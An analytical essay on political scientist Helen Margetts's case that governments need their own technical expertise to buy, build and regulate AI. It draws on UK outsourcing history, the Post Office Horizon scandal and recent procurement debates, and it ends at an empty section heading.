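# Helen Margetts on why governments need their own AI expertise

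## Who Margetts is, and how governments lost their computing expertise

Helen Margetts is a political scientist who studies how governments use computers. She is Professor of Society and the Internet at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that she once directed. Until June 2025 she also ran the public policy programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In an interview with Anya Pearson, *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, she recalled that she took a first degree in mathematics and worked briefly in private-sector computing. A biographical note at the bookseller Schweitzer Online dates that job, as a programmer and systems analyst, to 1984–89. She then took a master's degree in politics and public administration at the London School of Economics (LSE), where nobody mentioned computers.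 She assumed that government had large systems and went looking for them. This led to a PhD and then her first book, *Information Technology in Government* (1999), which compared the United States and the UK. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), she told MPs that digital government was "quite a sad and lonely thing" to write about in the 1990s.

Since then Margetts has argued that a government which hands its computing to outside firms loses the knowledge it needs to control them, and she now applies the argument to AI. Her subject is state capacity, which means a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. Here that ability depends on the government's technical staff, data, systems and organisation. In-house expertise is technical knowledge held by people the government employs, whether they build, buy or regulate systems. Outsourcing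 means paying an outside firm to build or run a system or service that government would otherwise run itself. Most of her evidence comes from the UK, and most of it concerns the technology that government uses rather than the companies it regulates.

### From builder to customer

The British government was once good at computing but later became bad at it. The Post Office, then a government department, developed a programmable digital computer in 1943, which codebreakers used at Bletchley Park. Margetts and Patrick Dunleavy of the LSE, her co-author for decades, write in *The political economy of digital government* (2024) that civil departments in the English-speaking countries led in large-scale computing into the 1960s. In those years agencies often designed large systems themselves and sometimes built them, according to *The Advent of a 'Digital State' and Government-business Relations*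 (Bastow, Dunleavy and colleagues, 2000), a conference paper that Margetts co-wrote.

Departments first lost expertise because demand for programmers outran supply. They struggled to recruit, and by the end of the 1970s they were turning to contractors for skills they lacked. In the 1980s ministers also began to favour outsourcing as a matter of policy. They adopted what scholars call new public management, a set of reforms that brought business methods and outside contracts into public services, and applied it especially strongly to computing. In 1994 the minister for public service, William Waldegrave, called IT development an area "from which it was best for the Government to withdraw". Bastow and colleagues cite trade-press figures on how much of the civil service's IT spending went to outside contractors: 23 per cent in 1993 and 30 per cent two years later, with a forecast of 54 per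 cent for 2000. Margetts told the MPs in 2019 that there had been "a very explicit decision" to outsource all technical knowledge between the 1990s and about 2010. Waldegrave's words support her claim that the decision was explicit, but "all" is too strong if nearly half the budget was still outside the contracts in 2000, as projected.

The largest deal of the period came in 1994, when the Inland Revenue, the tax authority that later became part of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), signed a ten-year, £1 billion contract with Electronic Data Systems (EDS). EDS was a systems integrator, a large computer services company that builds and runs custom systems for government under long, high-value contracts. Margetts (2021) calls the deal the largest IT outsourcing contract in the world at the time in *The good, the bad and the scapegoat*. Almost 2,000 staff moved to EDS. By 1999–2000 the contract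 was worth £250 million a year, compared with an original average of £100 million. EDS had by then won substantial work outside the first deal, including the systems for self-assessment of income tax. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, saw a risk of vendor lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that the customer cannot credibly threaten to leave.

More than 17,000 government staff moved to computer companies in about a decade. That number overstates the loss of technical skill, since the biggest transfer, of 4,000 people from National Savings to Siemens, included nearly everyone at three offices, not just technical staff. The transfers also helped concentrate the market, because European law required the new employer to match the old conditions of employment, which only very large firms could easily do. Of 37 government contracts worth over £50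 million each, EDS held 44 per cent by value and the British firm ICL 22 per cent.

Officials expected to remain "intelligent customers", able to specify what they wanted and judge what they got. Bastow and colleagues doubted this, because the best-paid and most inventive work had moved to the companies. The work left in government was mostly routine contract management, which would attract weaker candidates, so the ability to buy well would decline faster the longer outsourcing went on. They also explained why senior officials would accept this. An official who renewed a system in-house had to hire expensive specialists, redesign the department's work and answer to Parliament if the project failed. A contract spared them most of this, and was easiest to write if the supplier took over existing operations largely unchanged. When ministers set up the Child Support Agency in 1993, it got a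 second-hand system from EDS with black-and-white terminals, a decade into the personal computer era. The reasoning is plausible and fits the cases, but the paper doesn't measure what officials knew before and after outsourcing.

Such arrangements left behind many legacy systems, old computer systems that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change or replace. As late as 2020, auditors found Border Force staff checking travellers against a 26-year-old system. Outsourced departments were also slow to use the internet. In late 1999 only 100 of the Benefits Agency's 68,000 staff had a computer that could run a web browser, so almost nobody there could view the agency's own website. Ten years later the Department for Work and Pensions handled 0.5 per cent of its dealings with the public online, although more than half of the people it served had broadband.

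The tax contract came up for renewal in 2004 and went to Cap Gemini Ernst & Young, with Fujitsu as a partner, for an initial £4.3 billion. Margetts reports that the deal was so complex that the winner's share price fell on the news. The contract, known as Aspire, was later extended. Margetts and Dunleavy put its full value at £10 billion and say that it took 84 per cent of HMRC's technology spending. In 2014 HMRC announced that it would end the contract and budgeted £700 million just for the move to new suppliers. But Capgemini was still working for HMRC ten years later, according to an analysis in The Conversation.

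### The seven-country comparison

Large computer projects go wrong in many places, including private companies, so the British record might have been ordinary. Dunleavy, Margetts, Bastow and Tinkler tested this in *Digital Era Governance* (2008, first published in 2006) by comparing the UK with the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Japan. Their case studies came mainly from taxation, social security and immigration.

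An earlier conference paper, *Government IT Performance and the Power of the IT Industry* (2004), describes the method. The researchers judged the power of suppliers by the pattern of contracts, the market and technical dominance of the largest firms, and how much expertise government had kept. They judged performance by the number of disastrous or cancelled projects, whether government paid competitive prices, and how modern its systems were compared with those of private firms in the same country. They then used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how far each country belongs to a category, such as "powerful IT industry", instead of giving a yes or no. Countries that scored high on supplier power scored low on performance.

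The Netherlands came out best and the UK worst, as Craig Berry notes in one of the reviews collected in LSE's *Journal Reviews of Digital Era Governance*. Dutch agencies also bought from private firms, but they split the work into small packages, rarely above $1 million, and kept enough skilled staff to manage them, according to Prospect's *Public sector IT failures* (2005). Britain placed contracts larger than any found elsewhere, and few companies could bid for them. Margetts and her co-authors call the UK an outlier for its performance, the size and length of its contracts, and the concentration of its market, according to Hale (2011) in *Professor Margetts acts as an expert witness to the House of Commons*. The MPs who heard her evidence that March concluded in July that reliance on large contractors, combined with a lack of in-house skills, was a "recipe for rip-offs", in the words of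 UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on Government and IT* (2011). The committee's chair had opened the hearing by citing her study, so the MPs' conclusion does not independently confirm it.

Japan fits the pattern less well. It had cancelled only one government IT project in two decades, and Government Technology's *Digital Era Governance*, a review of the book, counts it with Canada and the United States among the countries that kept fairly strong in-house capacity. Yet the book's publisher groups Japan with the UK and Australia as countries whose policies worked less well. High prices may be part of the reason. Japanese suppliers would finish a failing project at a loss, and officials let them recover the money later, so Japan probably avoided cancellations by paying more. A country can therefore have capable officials and few cancelled projects but still do badly on another of the measures.

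Seven cases are also too few to establish causes. The UK was extreme on contract size, contract length and market concentration, so the comparison can't show which of them caused its failures. The effect of in-house expertise is even harder to isolate, because the researchers counted its absence as one part of their index of supplier power. That index could have shown much the same association even if dominant firms alone had caused the failures. Failed projects may also have contributed to outsourcing. Bastow and colleagues say that departments outsourced partly because several public disasters had made them afraid to run projects themselves. The scores themselves are the researchers' judgements, based on qualitative evidence.

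Prospect points to two other British peculiarities. Britain runs services such as driving licences nationally, while other large countries might run them by region. It also has a habit of passing tax and welfare measures before anyone has designed or tested the systems for them, which Dunleavy and Margetts call "political hyperactivism". When ministers introduced tax credits at short notice, EDS met the deadline by cutting back its software tests, and the resulting bugs contributed to £1.9 billion in overpayments. Better technical staff could have warned of the danger, but they could not have overruled the minister.

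The comparison does show that rich countries with similar tasks got different results, so failure on the British scale was avoidable. The Dutch case shows that a government can rely on private suppliers and do well if it keeps the contracts small and retains the skills to manage them. There is a hint of the same pattern within the UK, where all agencies had the same procurement rules and ministers. Bastow and colleagues observed that some of the most forward-looking agencies had kept in-house teams or worked closely with their suppliers, although well-run agencies may simply be more likely to do these things.

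### The Post Office Horizon case

On 23 April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 people who had worked for the Post Office. They were among hundreds convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 2000 and 2014 because Horizon, the accounting system in post office branches, showed money missing. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which the Post Office introduced in 1999. Errors in the system had caused it to report shortfalls that did not exist.

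Margetts published her account a week later. She wrote that the Post Office, like most departments, had outsourced its computing in the 1990s and then gave the systems as little attention as it could, assuming that the huge value of the contract guaranteed reliability. When Horizon's figures differed from a subpostmaster's, officials believed Horizon's. She called such legacy systems an "accountability vacuum", meaning whole areas of administration that nobody feels responsible for, and objected to putting all the blame on the supplier or the software.

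The technical record supports much of this. *What went wrong with Horizon*, on Bentham's Gaze, describes the faults in the High Court's judgment on the system. In one, a crash during a transfer of £4,000 between two stock accounts left the branch with two receipts and an apparent loss of £4,000. In another, a discrepancy disappeared from the screen at the counter but stayed in the central accounts, where the subpostmaster could not see it. Fujitsu could also alter branch accounts from outside, which the Post Office had denied for years, and the change would look like the subpostmaster's own work. The judge traced the Post Office's position at the trial to witness statements by Fujitsu employees, which Fujitsu later corrected. The Post Office depended on its supplier to tell it how its own system worked, which is the position Margetts describes. The Conversation adds that the contract limited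 the data the Post Office could obtain, and set targets for how fast Fujitsu fixed bugs but not for how well it fixed them.

She is less convincing when she says that Horizon was "not particularly complicated". It handled millions of transactions a day across thousands of branches with unreliable connections, so some errors were inevitable however good the staff were. The injustice therefore lies in how people responded to those errors.

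Bentham's Gaze attributes the Post Office scandal to prosecutors who disclosed too little, poor oversight by managers and government, and courts that were not sceptical enough of computer evidence. The Institute for Government's *Six lessons government should learn from the Post Office scandal* points out that the Post Office had its own powers of prosecution and that courts presumed a computer was working properly unless someone proved otherwise. Defendants had little means of doing so. An incident at a branch in Lepton in 2012 shows that a lack of knowledge was not always the obstacle. The data the Post Office normally consulted indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed a customer's payment. He denied it and brought in a forensic accountant, and when a Fujitsu engineer checked the fuller audit records, which were available to anyone who asked, they showed that the subpostmaster was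 right.

The idea of an accountability vacuum partly answers this objection, because it covers more than a shortage of skills. It describes well what happened above the branches. The Post Office was a public corporation with its own board and the government as its only shareholder. Ministers signed letters saying that Horizon was an operational matter for the company. The Institute for Government concludes that anyone in the chain who wanted to believe the problem was someone else's responsibility had many others to point to.

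It fits the prosecutions badly. Identifiable people at the Post Office decided to bring charges, and they were responsible for disclosing evidence. The legal presumption that computers work correctly would also have applied to a system that civil servants had written. In-house engineers might have told the Post Office sooner that Horizon was unreliable, but someone would still have had to listen to them and tell the defence. In 2021, Margetts asked for old and unglamorous systems to have the kind of accountability and transparency that government was beginning to apply to AI. She did not claim that hiring more technical staff would have been enough.

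## Why AI makes the case for in-house expertise stronger, and where it can be challenged

Margetts wants government to have three abilities. Officials who buy AI must be able to specify it, test it and turn it down. Officials who build it need programmers, data and computing power. Regulators must understand how companies use AI well enough to enforce the law. An argument for one of these abilities may give little support to the others. The Dutch agencies in the seven-country comparison, for example, did well as skilled buyers while relying on private firms.

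AI is harder to scrutinise than the old systems were. With Horizon, an engineer who looked at the full audit records could work out what had happened. Much modern AI is machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Margetts told Pearson that anyone can scrutinise a system's rules, but that a data-driven system is "like a black box". Her case for expertise rests on four premises, each open to challenge.

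### Public decisions and private ones

In *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, Margetts (2022) starts by claiming that public decisions carry more moral weight than commercial ones. Biased targeting of customers by Amazon may cause offence, but a biased decision about a prison sentence or a benefit claim does far more harm, and people rightly expect to know the reasons for it. In *Rethink government with AI* (2019), she and Cosmina Dorobantu, her co-director at the Turing, had already urged policymakers to use data to make public services fair as well as efficient. The two later joined Ben MacArthur in calling for a "distinctly public sector approach" to AI in *Resilient government requires data science reform*.

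Amazon is an easy comparison, however. Like government, banks and employers make decisions that shape people's lives. At a House of Lords hearing where Margetts also spoke, the Cambridge researcher Adrian Weller described how a bank might demand more data from a loan applicant from an underrepresented group (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A better reason to treat government differently is that people often cannot go elsewhere. Margetts told the hearing that anyone who wants universal credit, the main UK welfare payment, has to hand over their data.

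Even so, this premise only supports higher standards for public AI, which government could write into a contract. For it to support in-house staff as well, Margetts has to show that government needs such staff to enforce the standards.

### Losing control of outsourced AI

She argues that AI is not suited to the kind of outsourcing that government used for its large IT contracts, because government loses control of key features. Her example is US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which could not explain the failure rates of its biometric scanning. The example comes from *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a study of AI in US federal agencies. CBP had tried out iris scanning, which identifies travellers by the patterns in their eyes, and admitted in an internal report that it could not tell what had caused the failures because the technology was proprietary. Bloomberg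 Law reported in 2020 that the contractor did not want to disclose how the technology worked.

Bloomberg Law also links these unexplained flaws to CBP's decision to drop iris scanning in favour of facial recognition. Biometric Update, a trade publication, gives more ordinary reasons: the scanners captured too few irises, and photographs of faces are easier to obtain. Engstrom and colleagues give no technical details of the failures. The case shows that a supplier's secrecy can stop an agency from diagnosing a fault, but it doesn't show how much damage the secrecy did. The agency's facial recognition systems were also proprietary technology from private vendors.

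A well-drafted contract might have solved the problem by requiring the supplier to disclose more. Government can also test a system without seeing inside it. CBP works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to evaluate vendors' products. Such tests can show how often a system fails, and for whom, even if they can't show why. Building the system in-house would not guarantee an explanation either, because many of the more advanced AI tools are not fully explainable, as Engstrom and colleagues point out. But somebody in government still has to draft the contract and understand the tests, so the objection weakens the case for building AI in-house without weakening the case for knowing how to buy it.

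Margetts takes her evidence that agencies can build AI from the same study. The researchers searched public sources on 142 agencies in 2019 and found 157 uses of AI, some of them only planned, at 64 agencies. Agency staff were the main developers of 84, or 53 per cent. Margetts reads this as a sign that agencies realise the importance of capacity, but it is weaker evidence that they have it. Only a third of the 157 were in full operation, and the researchers could clearly rate only 12 per cent as highly sophisticated, although they found too little published detail to judge 61 per cent. The survey also did not compare how well in-house and bought tools worked.

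One of the study's cases shows how much can depend on a single official. At the Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims, Gerald Ray worked in an appeals office that was allowed to employ only lawyers. He looked for lawyers who were also good at data analysis and software, and they became the core of the team that built the agency's early prototypes. The agency tried a tool that grouped similar appeals so that staff could work through them in sequence, and reported a 12 per cent cut in processing time. Staff chose whether to use the tool, so some of the gain may have come from more motivated staff choosing it.

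### Buying what you cannot judge

Local councils are Margetts's main example of buyers at a disadvantage. In 2019 she asked the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee whether companies would sell councils things called AI or blockchain that nobody at the council had the expertise to understand. Four years later she told the Lords that companies were marketing such tools very heavily to councils, and that this could cause trouble if a council used them as black boxes. At the same hearing, Weller said a 2019 Guardian investigation had found 140 of 408 councils using privately developed risk-assessment software, particularly for benefit claims. Weller also cited the Data Justice Lab, a research group, which in 2018 had found 53 of 96 local authorities using algorithms for prediction, risk assessment or help with decisions.

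The figures show that such tools were common, but not that councils had bought bad ones, and Margetts did not name any council that a supplier had misled. Weller noted that companies usually profit from making their algorithms work, but added that this incentive is weak when a tool fails mainly for people who are missing from the data. It is also doubtful that every council needs its own specialists, since one central team could test a product for all of them.

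A hypothetical example, which is not Margetts's own, shows what an informed buyer would want to know. A council screens 10,000 children, of whom 200 are at risk of abuse or neglect. A company offers a tool that correctly flags 80 per cent of the children at risk and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
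| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 children the tool flags, 160, or 14 per cent, are at risk. The company could truthfully advertise that it classifies about 90 per cent of children correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would get 98 per cent right. An informed buyer would therefore ask what share of the flagged children are at risk.

The buyer would also ask where the company had tested the tool. If 1,000 of the 10,000 children had been at risk, the same tool would have flagged 1,700 and been right about 47 per cent of them, so an impressive trial elsewhere could mislead a council with fewer cases. The buyer would ask what "at risk" meant in the training data too, because records of past referrals show which families social workers noticed, not which children came to harm. The council would also need to know whether the tool makes more errors with some groups, whether its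 social workers already do better without it, and who would visit 1,140 families.

Margetts has a related doubt about individual scores. If an algorithm puts someone's risk of reoffending at 65 per cent, she asked the Lords, "what does that really mean?" At best, it means about 65 of every 100 people with that score will reoffend, and even that holds only if someone has checked the scores against what happened to similar people. It doesn't identify which 65. In the council example, a child's chance of being at risk is 2 per cent before a flag and 14 per cent after one. That might help social workers decide which cases to look at first, but it is a poor reason to accuse a parent.

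Margetts is more comfortable with forecasts of total demand, such as how many childcare places an area will need. But she warned MPs that the next question will be "Yes, but which children?" The most admired tool for answering that question, in Pittsburgh, uses records of families' dealings with public agencies throughout the children's lives. Councils rarely have such records.

Elected councillors have to decide whether finding 160 children justifies wrongly suspecting the families of 980 others. Statistical knowledge can't settle that question, but they need someone to work out the numbers before they can decide sensibly.

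### Regulating companies that use AI

Margetts told MPs in 2019 that understanding AI was "not just a luxury or a nice to have" for bodies such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Companies, not government, run most of the AI that these bodies deal with, but regulators may still need to build some of their own. A body that polices online scams or hate speech needs software to detect them, or at least enough knowledge to oversee the companies that detect them, and offenders keep changing their methods to evade detection.

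The Office for AI, a UK government unit, commissioned Margetts's programme at the Alan Turing Institute to study how the UK's nearly 100 regulators were coping with AI. The resulting report, *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), which she co-wrote, drew on interviews with regulators' staff. Many regulators had barely started to deal with AI. They lacked skills and money, did not coordinate enough, and struggled to attract and keep specialists. The report proposed a shared hub to track how companies use AI, look for gaps in regulation, train staff and build common tools. In 2026, *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, still described some regulators as slower to respond to AI than the four that oversee competition, communications, data protection and finance.

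The interviews show that regulators felt unprepared, but not that harmful AI got past them. The report also called for the hub to be hosted by an independent and well-established centre of AI expertise, a description that fits the Turing itself. And the law can reduce how much regulators must find out for themselves by putting the burden of proof on companies, as it does when drug makers have to show that a medicine is safe. Regulators would still need people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one, though a shared pool of experts might be enough for the smaller ones.

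### The exam-grading algorithm

In 2020 the pandemic stopped pupils in England from sitting their exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, devised a statistical model that set grades partly from each school's past results. It lowered many of the grades teachers had proposed, and ministers abandoned it after a public outcry. A public body had designed the model, and no supplier's trade secrets stood in the way of understanding it, but public ownership was not enough to prevent the failure.

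Margetts attributes the episode to "poor statistical processes". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", which she gives as an example of politicians using technology to shift blame. Her argument can still hold if owning a system is different from having the right experts oversee it. That distinction is fair, but if every public failure counts as evidence that the right experts were missing, no failure could count against her argument.

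Ofqual was also a specialist body whose daily work was exam standards. Part of its difficulty came from a policy choice. Ministers wanted to avoid grade inflation, and a model that ties grades to a school's record will mark down some able pupils at schools that have done badly. Better statisticians could have measured how many pupils this would affect, but they would have had no special authority to decide whether it was fair.

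### Depending on American models

Margetts's 2022 essay came out before ChatGPT made large language models widely popular. These AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions, write and carry out tasks, but training a leading one costs more than most governments could justify. Government already relied on systems integrators for its old systems. Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright (2024) write in *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* that it now also depends on Silicon Valley companies for cloud computing and language models. They see in-house teams such as the government's Incubator for AI as a counterweight. Yet the Incubator built Humphrey, its set of AI tools for civil servants, on American companies' models, so its staff control only the software around those models.

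In June 2026 the US government temporarily put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, according to a July briefing by the House of Lords Library. OpenAI faced similar restrictions on GPT-5.6. All three models were available again by the time of the briefing, but the episode showed that a foreign government can decide who gets access. Cloud computing carries a separate risk, because the US CLOUD Act can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In March 2026 a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said the department had made no central assessment of what this meant for UK government data. This supports Margetts's case, because it shows a customer that has not examined its own dependence.

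Full self-sufficiency is not a realistic alternative. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank quoted in the Lords briefing, points out that the United States and China control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has defined sovereignty more modestly, as enough leverage to guarantee continued access, gained partly by buying from several suppliers. In *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), ai@cam, a University of Cambridge initiative, doubts that UK policy achieves even this and asks whether it amounts to "managed dependence".

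For a tool like Humphrey, independence could mean being able to replace one company's model with another's at short notice. That would require staff who control the software around the model, maintain tests based on real government work, and can tell whether the replacement is good enough. These are mostly the skills of an expert buyer, so this part of Margetts's argument holds even if government never trains its own model.

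Governments can be more independent if they use models with downloadable weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. A government that has downloaded them can run the model on its own machines and adapt it, and nobody can switch off or alter its copy remotely. But if it rents machines instead from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which together have almost two-thirds of the world cloud market, it still depends on American companies. Many of the strongest downloadable models come from China, which raises security concerns of a different kind. The weights also don't reveal what data a developer used or why the model gives a particular answer, so a department could be as puzzled by a failure as CBP was. And a department that runs its own model has to secure, test and update it, which takes more in-house expertise than paying a company to do so.

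### Whether government should use AI at all

Building up AI expertise might seem to presume that government should adopt AI, which Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, opposes in *Public policymaking*. He argues that AI finds correlations instead of causes and so reproduces existing injustices on a larger scale. If an algorithm labels a family as troubled, social services treat the family differently, which can make the label come true. He also thinks that AI devalues what people know about their own lives and offers technical fixes for political problems. His alternative is "decomputing", which means relying less on large-scale computing and giving more say to the people affected, for example through popular assemblies.

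McQuillan goes too far when he says that AI can only rehash the status quo and never produce genuine insights, a claim that later models have made outdated. His objection to how institutions use AI does not depend on that claim. Margetts draws the opposite lesson from biased data, arguing that algorithms make bias measurable and so can expose unfairness in courts or policing that people had only suspected. Government could accept her point without accepting automated decisions, because an analyst can look for bias in past sentencing without giving any defendant a risk score.

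McQuillan cites two scandals. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayments from benefit claimants who often owed nothing. It averaged people's annual income and did not use machine learning, so it is better evidence against careless automation than against AI. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. This case is more awkward for Margetts's argument, because the Netherlands came out best in her seven-country comparison. Dutch agencies may have lost skills between that comparison and the scandal, but their good record with IT projects did not prevent the wrongful accusations.

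Expertise can also help governments reject AI tools. A council that worked through the figures for the child-protection tool might well decide not to buy it. But a team hired to build AI may look for places to use it, and Margetts's writing usually begins with the opportunities. McQuillan's objection is weakest against her argument that regulators need expertise. Companies would keep using AI even if every government department stopped, and public officials would still need to understand what those companies were doing.

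## Her proposals on skills, procurement and organisation, and what became of them

In January 2019 Margetts told MPs how government could recover some of the expertise it had lost. The transcript, the Science and Technology Committee's *Digital Government* (2019), also includes evidence from Daniel Korski, whose firm PUBLIC invests in start-ups that want to work on public services. Five years later Margetts and two colleagues turned many of the same ideas into a plan for the new Labour government. Labour had already announced one part of the plan, a single digital centre, but in 2026 a new prime minister split the centre's work between departments.

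### Skills and pay

Margetts wanted officials to understand what technology could do and what stood in its way, but she did not want every civil servant to learn to code. Data scientists were hard to recruit because, she said, anyone with that title saw their salary multiply by about five and got calls from headhunters every day. But she thought government already employed many people who could help, because "data science is really statistics" and government had its own statistical service and many other analysts. She also wanted a digital profession across government, led from the centre.

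Korski called for a large "national school of government and technology", and Margetts agreed, because it would show that government took the subject seriously. He thought less of the existing staff than she did. He said companies that his firm supported had struggled to hold a conversation with the "supposed data science experts" in government. Both may be right, because a statistician can work out how many families a child-protection tool would wrongly flag without knowing how to connect the tool to a council's records. Retraining analysts would therefore help government more with judging AI than with building or maintaining it.

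The *State of digital government review* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals in the public sector. Even so, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, called for action on the shortage of digital skills in its March 2025 report on AI in government. DSIT replied in May 2026 that specialists would rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the civil service by 2030, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of the reply. In a civil service of about 500,000, that means 25,000 more people, of whom DSIT's 2,000 planned apprenticeships would supply 8 per cent. Departments could also reach the target by reclassifying analysts they already employ, which would add no expertise if only their job titles changed. Margetts would presumably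 approve if those analysts took on new work.

Pay is the main obstacle. MPs had earlier warned, Computer Weekly reported, that government relies too much on the goodwill of staff if it always pays less than other employers. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the Incubator for AI, told a later inquiry that salaries must be high enough that people "do not feel stupid for taking the job". She said younger people with a dream will accept less, and she favoured "tours of duty", in which specialists join government for a limited time. This would bring in skills quickly, but it doesn't fully fit Margetts's argument that governments need their own expertise, because specialists who leave after a couple of years take much of their knowledge with them.

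Government already pays market rates to some of the people who do this work. Contractors account for 40 per cent of digital staffing costs and earn three times a civil service salary, according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026), which summarises that inquiry's report. If so, a department could raise an employee's salary by half and still pay them half what a contractor gets, although pensions and job security would narrow the gap. The inquiry's MPs asked departments for plans to use fewer contractors. They also wanted 75 per cent of digital spending to come from day-to-day budgets, up from 43–46 per cent, with less from the capital budgets that pay for projects. This would make it easier to keep a permanent team on a system after the project that built it ends.

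### Smaller suppliers and work brought back inside

On procurement, Margetts asked for a "much more mixed market". Because large systems integrators had long dominated government computing, she wanted more small suppliers, officials who knew enough to work with them, and some work brought back into government. She cited the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, which had already brought much of its computing back in-house. An agency that can do the work itself has an alternative when a supplier charges too much.

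Korski also wanted government to break up big contracts and use more small companies, which would benefit a firm that invests in them. He emphasised opening the market, while Margetts also wanted government to do more itself. Korski said that many legacy systems had been good ideas in their day, but Margetts replied that integrators had sold some of them "because they could", knowing that government did not understand what it was buying. Neither thought that government should finish replacing its old systems before trying anything new.

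Small contracts also cause problems. Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at Glasgow University, told the same hearing that civil servants change jobs so often that small suppliers have to keep rebuilding relationships, while a large company can assign somebody to do this full time. Simon Hansford, who ran a small cloud company, described a two-year contract for hosting a system. Officials told him not to worry about lock-in because they could put the work out to tender again in two years. But the developer had built the software around features that only the host offered, so moving it would cost far more than the hosting. Hansford was not a neutral witness, because his company competed with the host, but his example still shows that a short contract gives little protection against lock-in if nobody on the buyer's side has looked at how the software works.

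Margetts's mixed market therefore needs more expertise from officials than the old contracts did, and government has been slow to acquire it. In June 2025 the Public Accounts Committee found that only 15 of the 6,000 people in government's commercial network worked full time on managing technology suppliers, from whom government buys about £14 billion a year (Markson, 2025, *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues*). Other officials manage suppliers as part of wider jobs, but the finding suggests that few specialise in dealing with technology companies.

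Officials have promised the Public Accounts Committee a strategy to guide departments on what to build and what to buy, according to Computer Weekly. Public bodies also seem to be talking to suppliers earlier. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness said public bodies had issued more than 4,500 notices inviting such talks in the first six months of the new Procurement Act. Early talks can help a buyer who knows what to ask, but the number of notices doesn't show whether the resulting contracts were any better.

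### Palantir and the case for partnership

In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, successor to the committee that had heard Margetts in 2019, published *Rewiring the state* (2026), the report of its inquiry into digital government. It describes a public sector dependent on a few large companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and a government that seems "worryingly comfortable" with this. The MPs were most concerned about Palantir, an American data company that supplies the NHS with its Federated Data Platform. They urged ministers to use a break clause in 2027 and either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier, according to the committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026).

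An in-house replacement would be a large-scale test of what Margetts called "re-governmentalising". It would also be risky. HMRC budgeted £700 million just for the move when it left its main contract, and the NHS would need engineers whom government already struggles to recruit. A British supplier would reduce the risk of a foreign government interfering, but it could lock in the NHS just as firmly.

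Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright accept that "there will always be a role for the private sector", as Margetts and colleagues put it in a digest of their plan. Margetts does not propose that a department build everything itself, which could leave people with worse services for years. The Tony Blair Institute argues for closer partnership with technology companies, which own the leading AI models.

The disagreement is about how much government must know before it enters a partnership. Evidence from the institute's own staff supports Margetts. Gilbert, now its senior director of AI according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), told the MPs' inquiry that digital expertise in government was "far below industry" and that the people in charge of technical work had often been director-general "of something else". Partnership would not fix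 that weakness, and officials who don't understand a product are poorly placed to negotiate its price or plan for leaving.

### The five-part plan of 2024

When Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright wrote their plan, several central teams shared responsibility for technology. The Government Digital Service (GDS), founded in 2011, managed government websites. The Central Digital and Data Office led on digital policy, the Incubator for AI built tools, and the AI Safety Institute tested the most advanced models. Margetts and colleagues thought this work was valuable but scattered. They proposed a single digital centre with its own minister, led by a director-general, the rank below the permanent secretary who heads a department. Labour had announced a merger days after winning the election, so the plan supported the merger but did not cause it.

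The second part was a digital leader of similar rank in every large department and agency. The authors cited the National Audit Office, which had found that generalists without technical expertise made most decisions about digital change. Korski had similarly asked in 2019 for a minister and a senior official in each department to drive innovation. Margetts had warned at the same hearing that appointing such people only within departments could reinforce the divisions between departments. She knew of departments that would not share a cloud platform with one of their own agencies, and said something was needed to "bang heads together".

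But she had also told MPs that legacy systems were almost impossible to generalise about, because each department had its own long contract and its own problems. A central team that ignored this could do a lot of damage. The plan proposed a federation, in which the centre would lend staff and tools and departments would adapt them. This is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't settle who decides when the two disagree. Departments control their own budgets and take the blame when a service fails, so a centre that can only offer advice will often lose. In 2019 Margetts recalled that GDS had once been responsible for senior digital appointments and agreed that government should revive the arrangement, which could give the centre more influence.

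The third and fourth parts concerned people outside the central departments. During the pandemic, more than a million children and their families lacked an adequate device or internet connection at home. Margetts and her co-authors wanted government to treat digital access as a "critical public service" and make a dedicated unit responsible for it. The fourth part was better guidance for staff. About one in five professionals in schools, hospitals, social care and the emergency services already used generative AI at work, but only 32 per cent felt they had clear guidance on it. The Central Digital and Data Office had published a framework for government, so part of the task was to get usable advice to teachers and nurses. The fifth part was more research on public-sector technology, with independent partners.

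### The estimate of 120 million transactions

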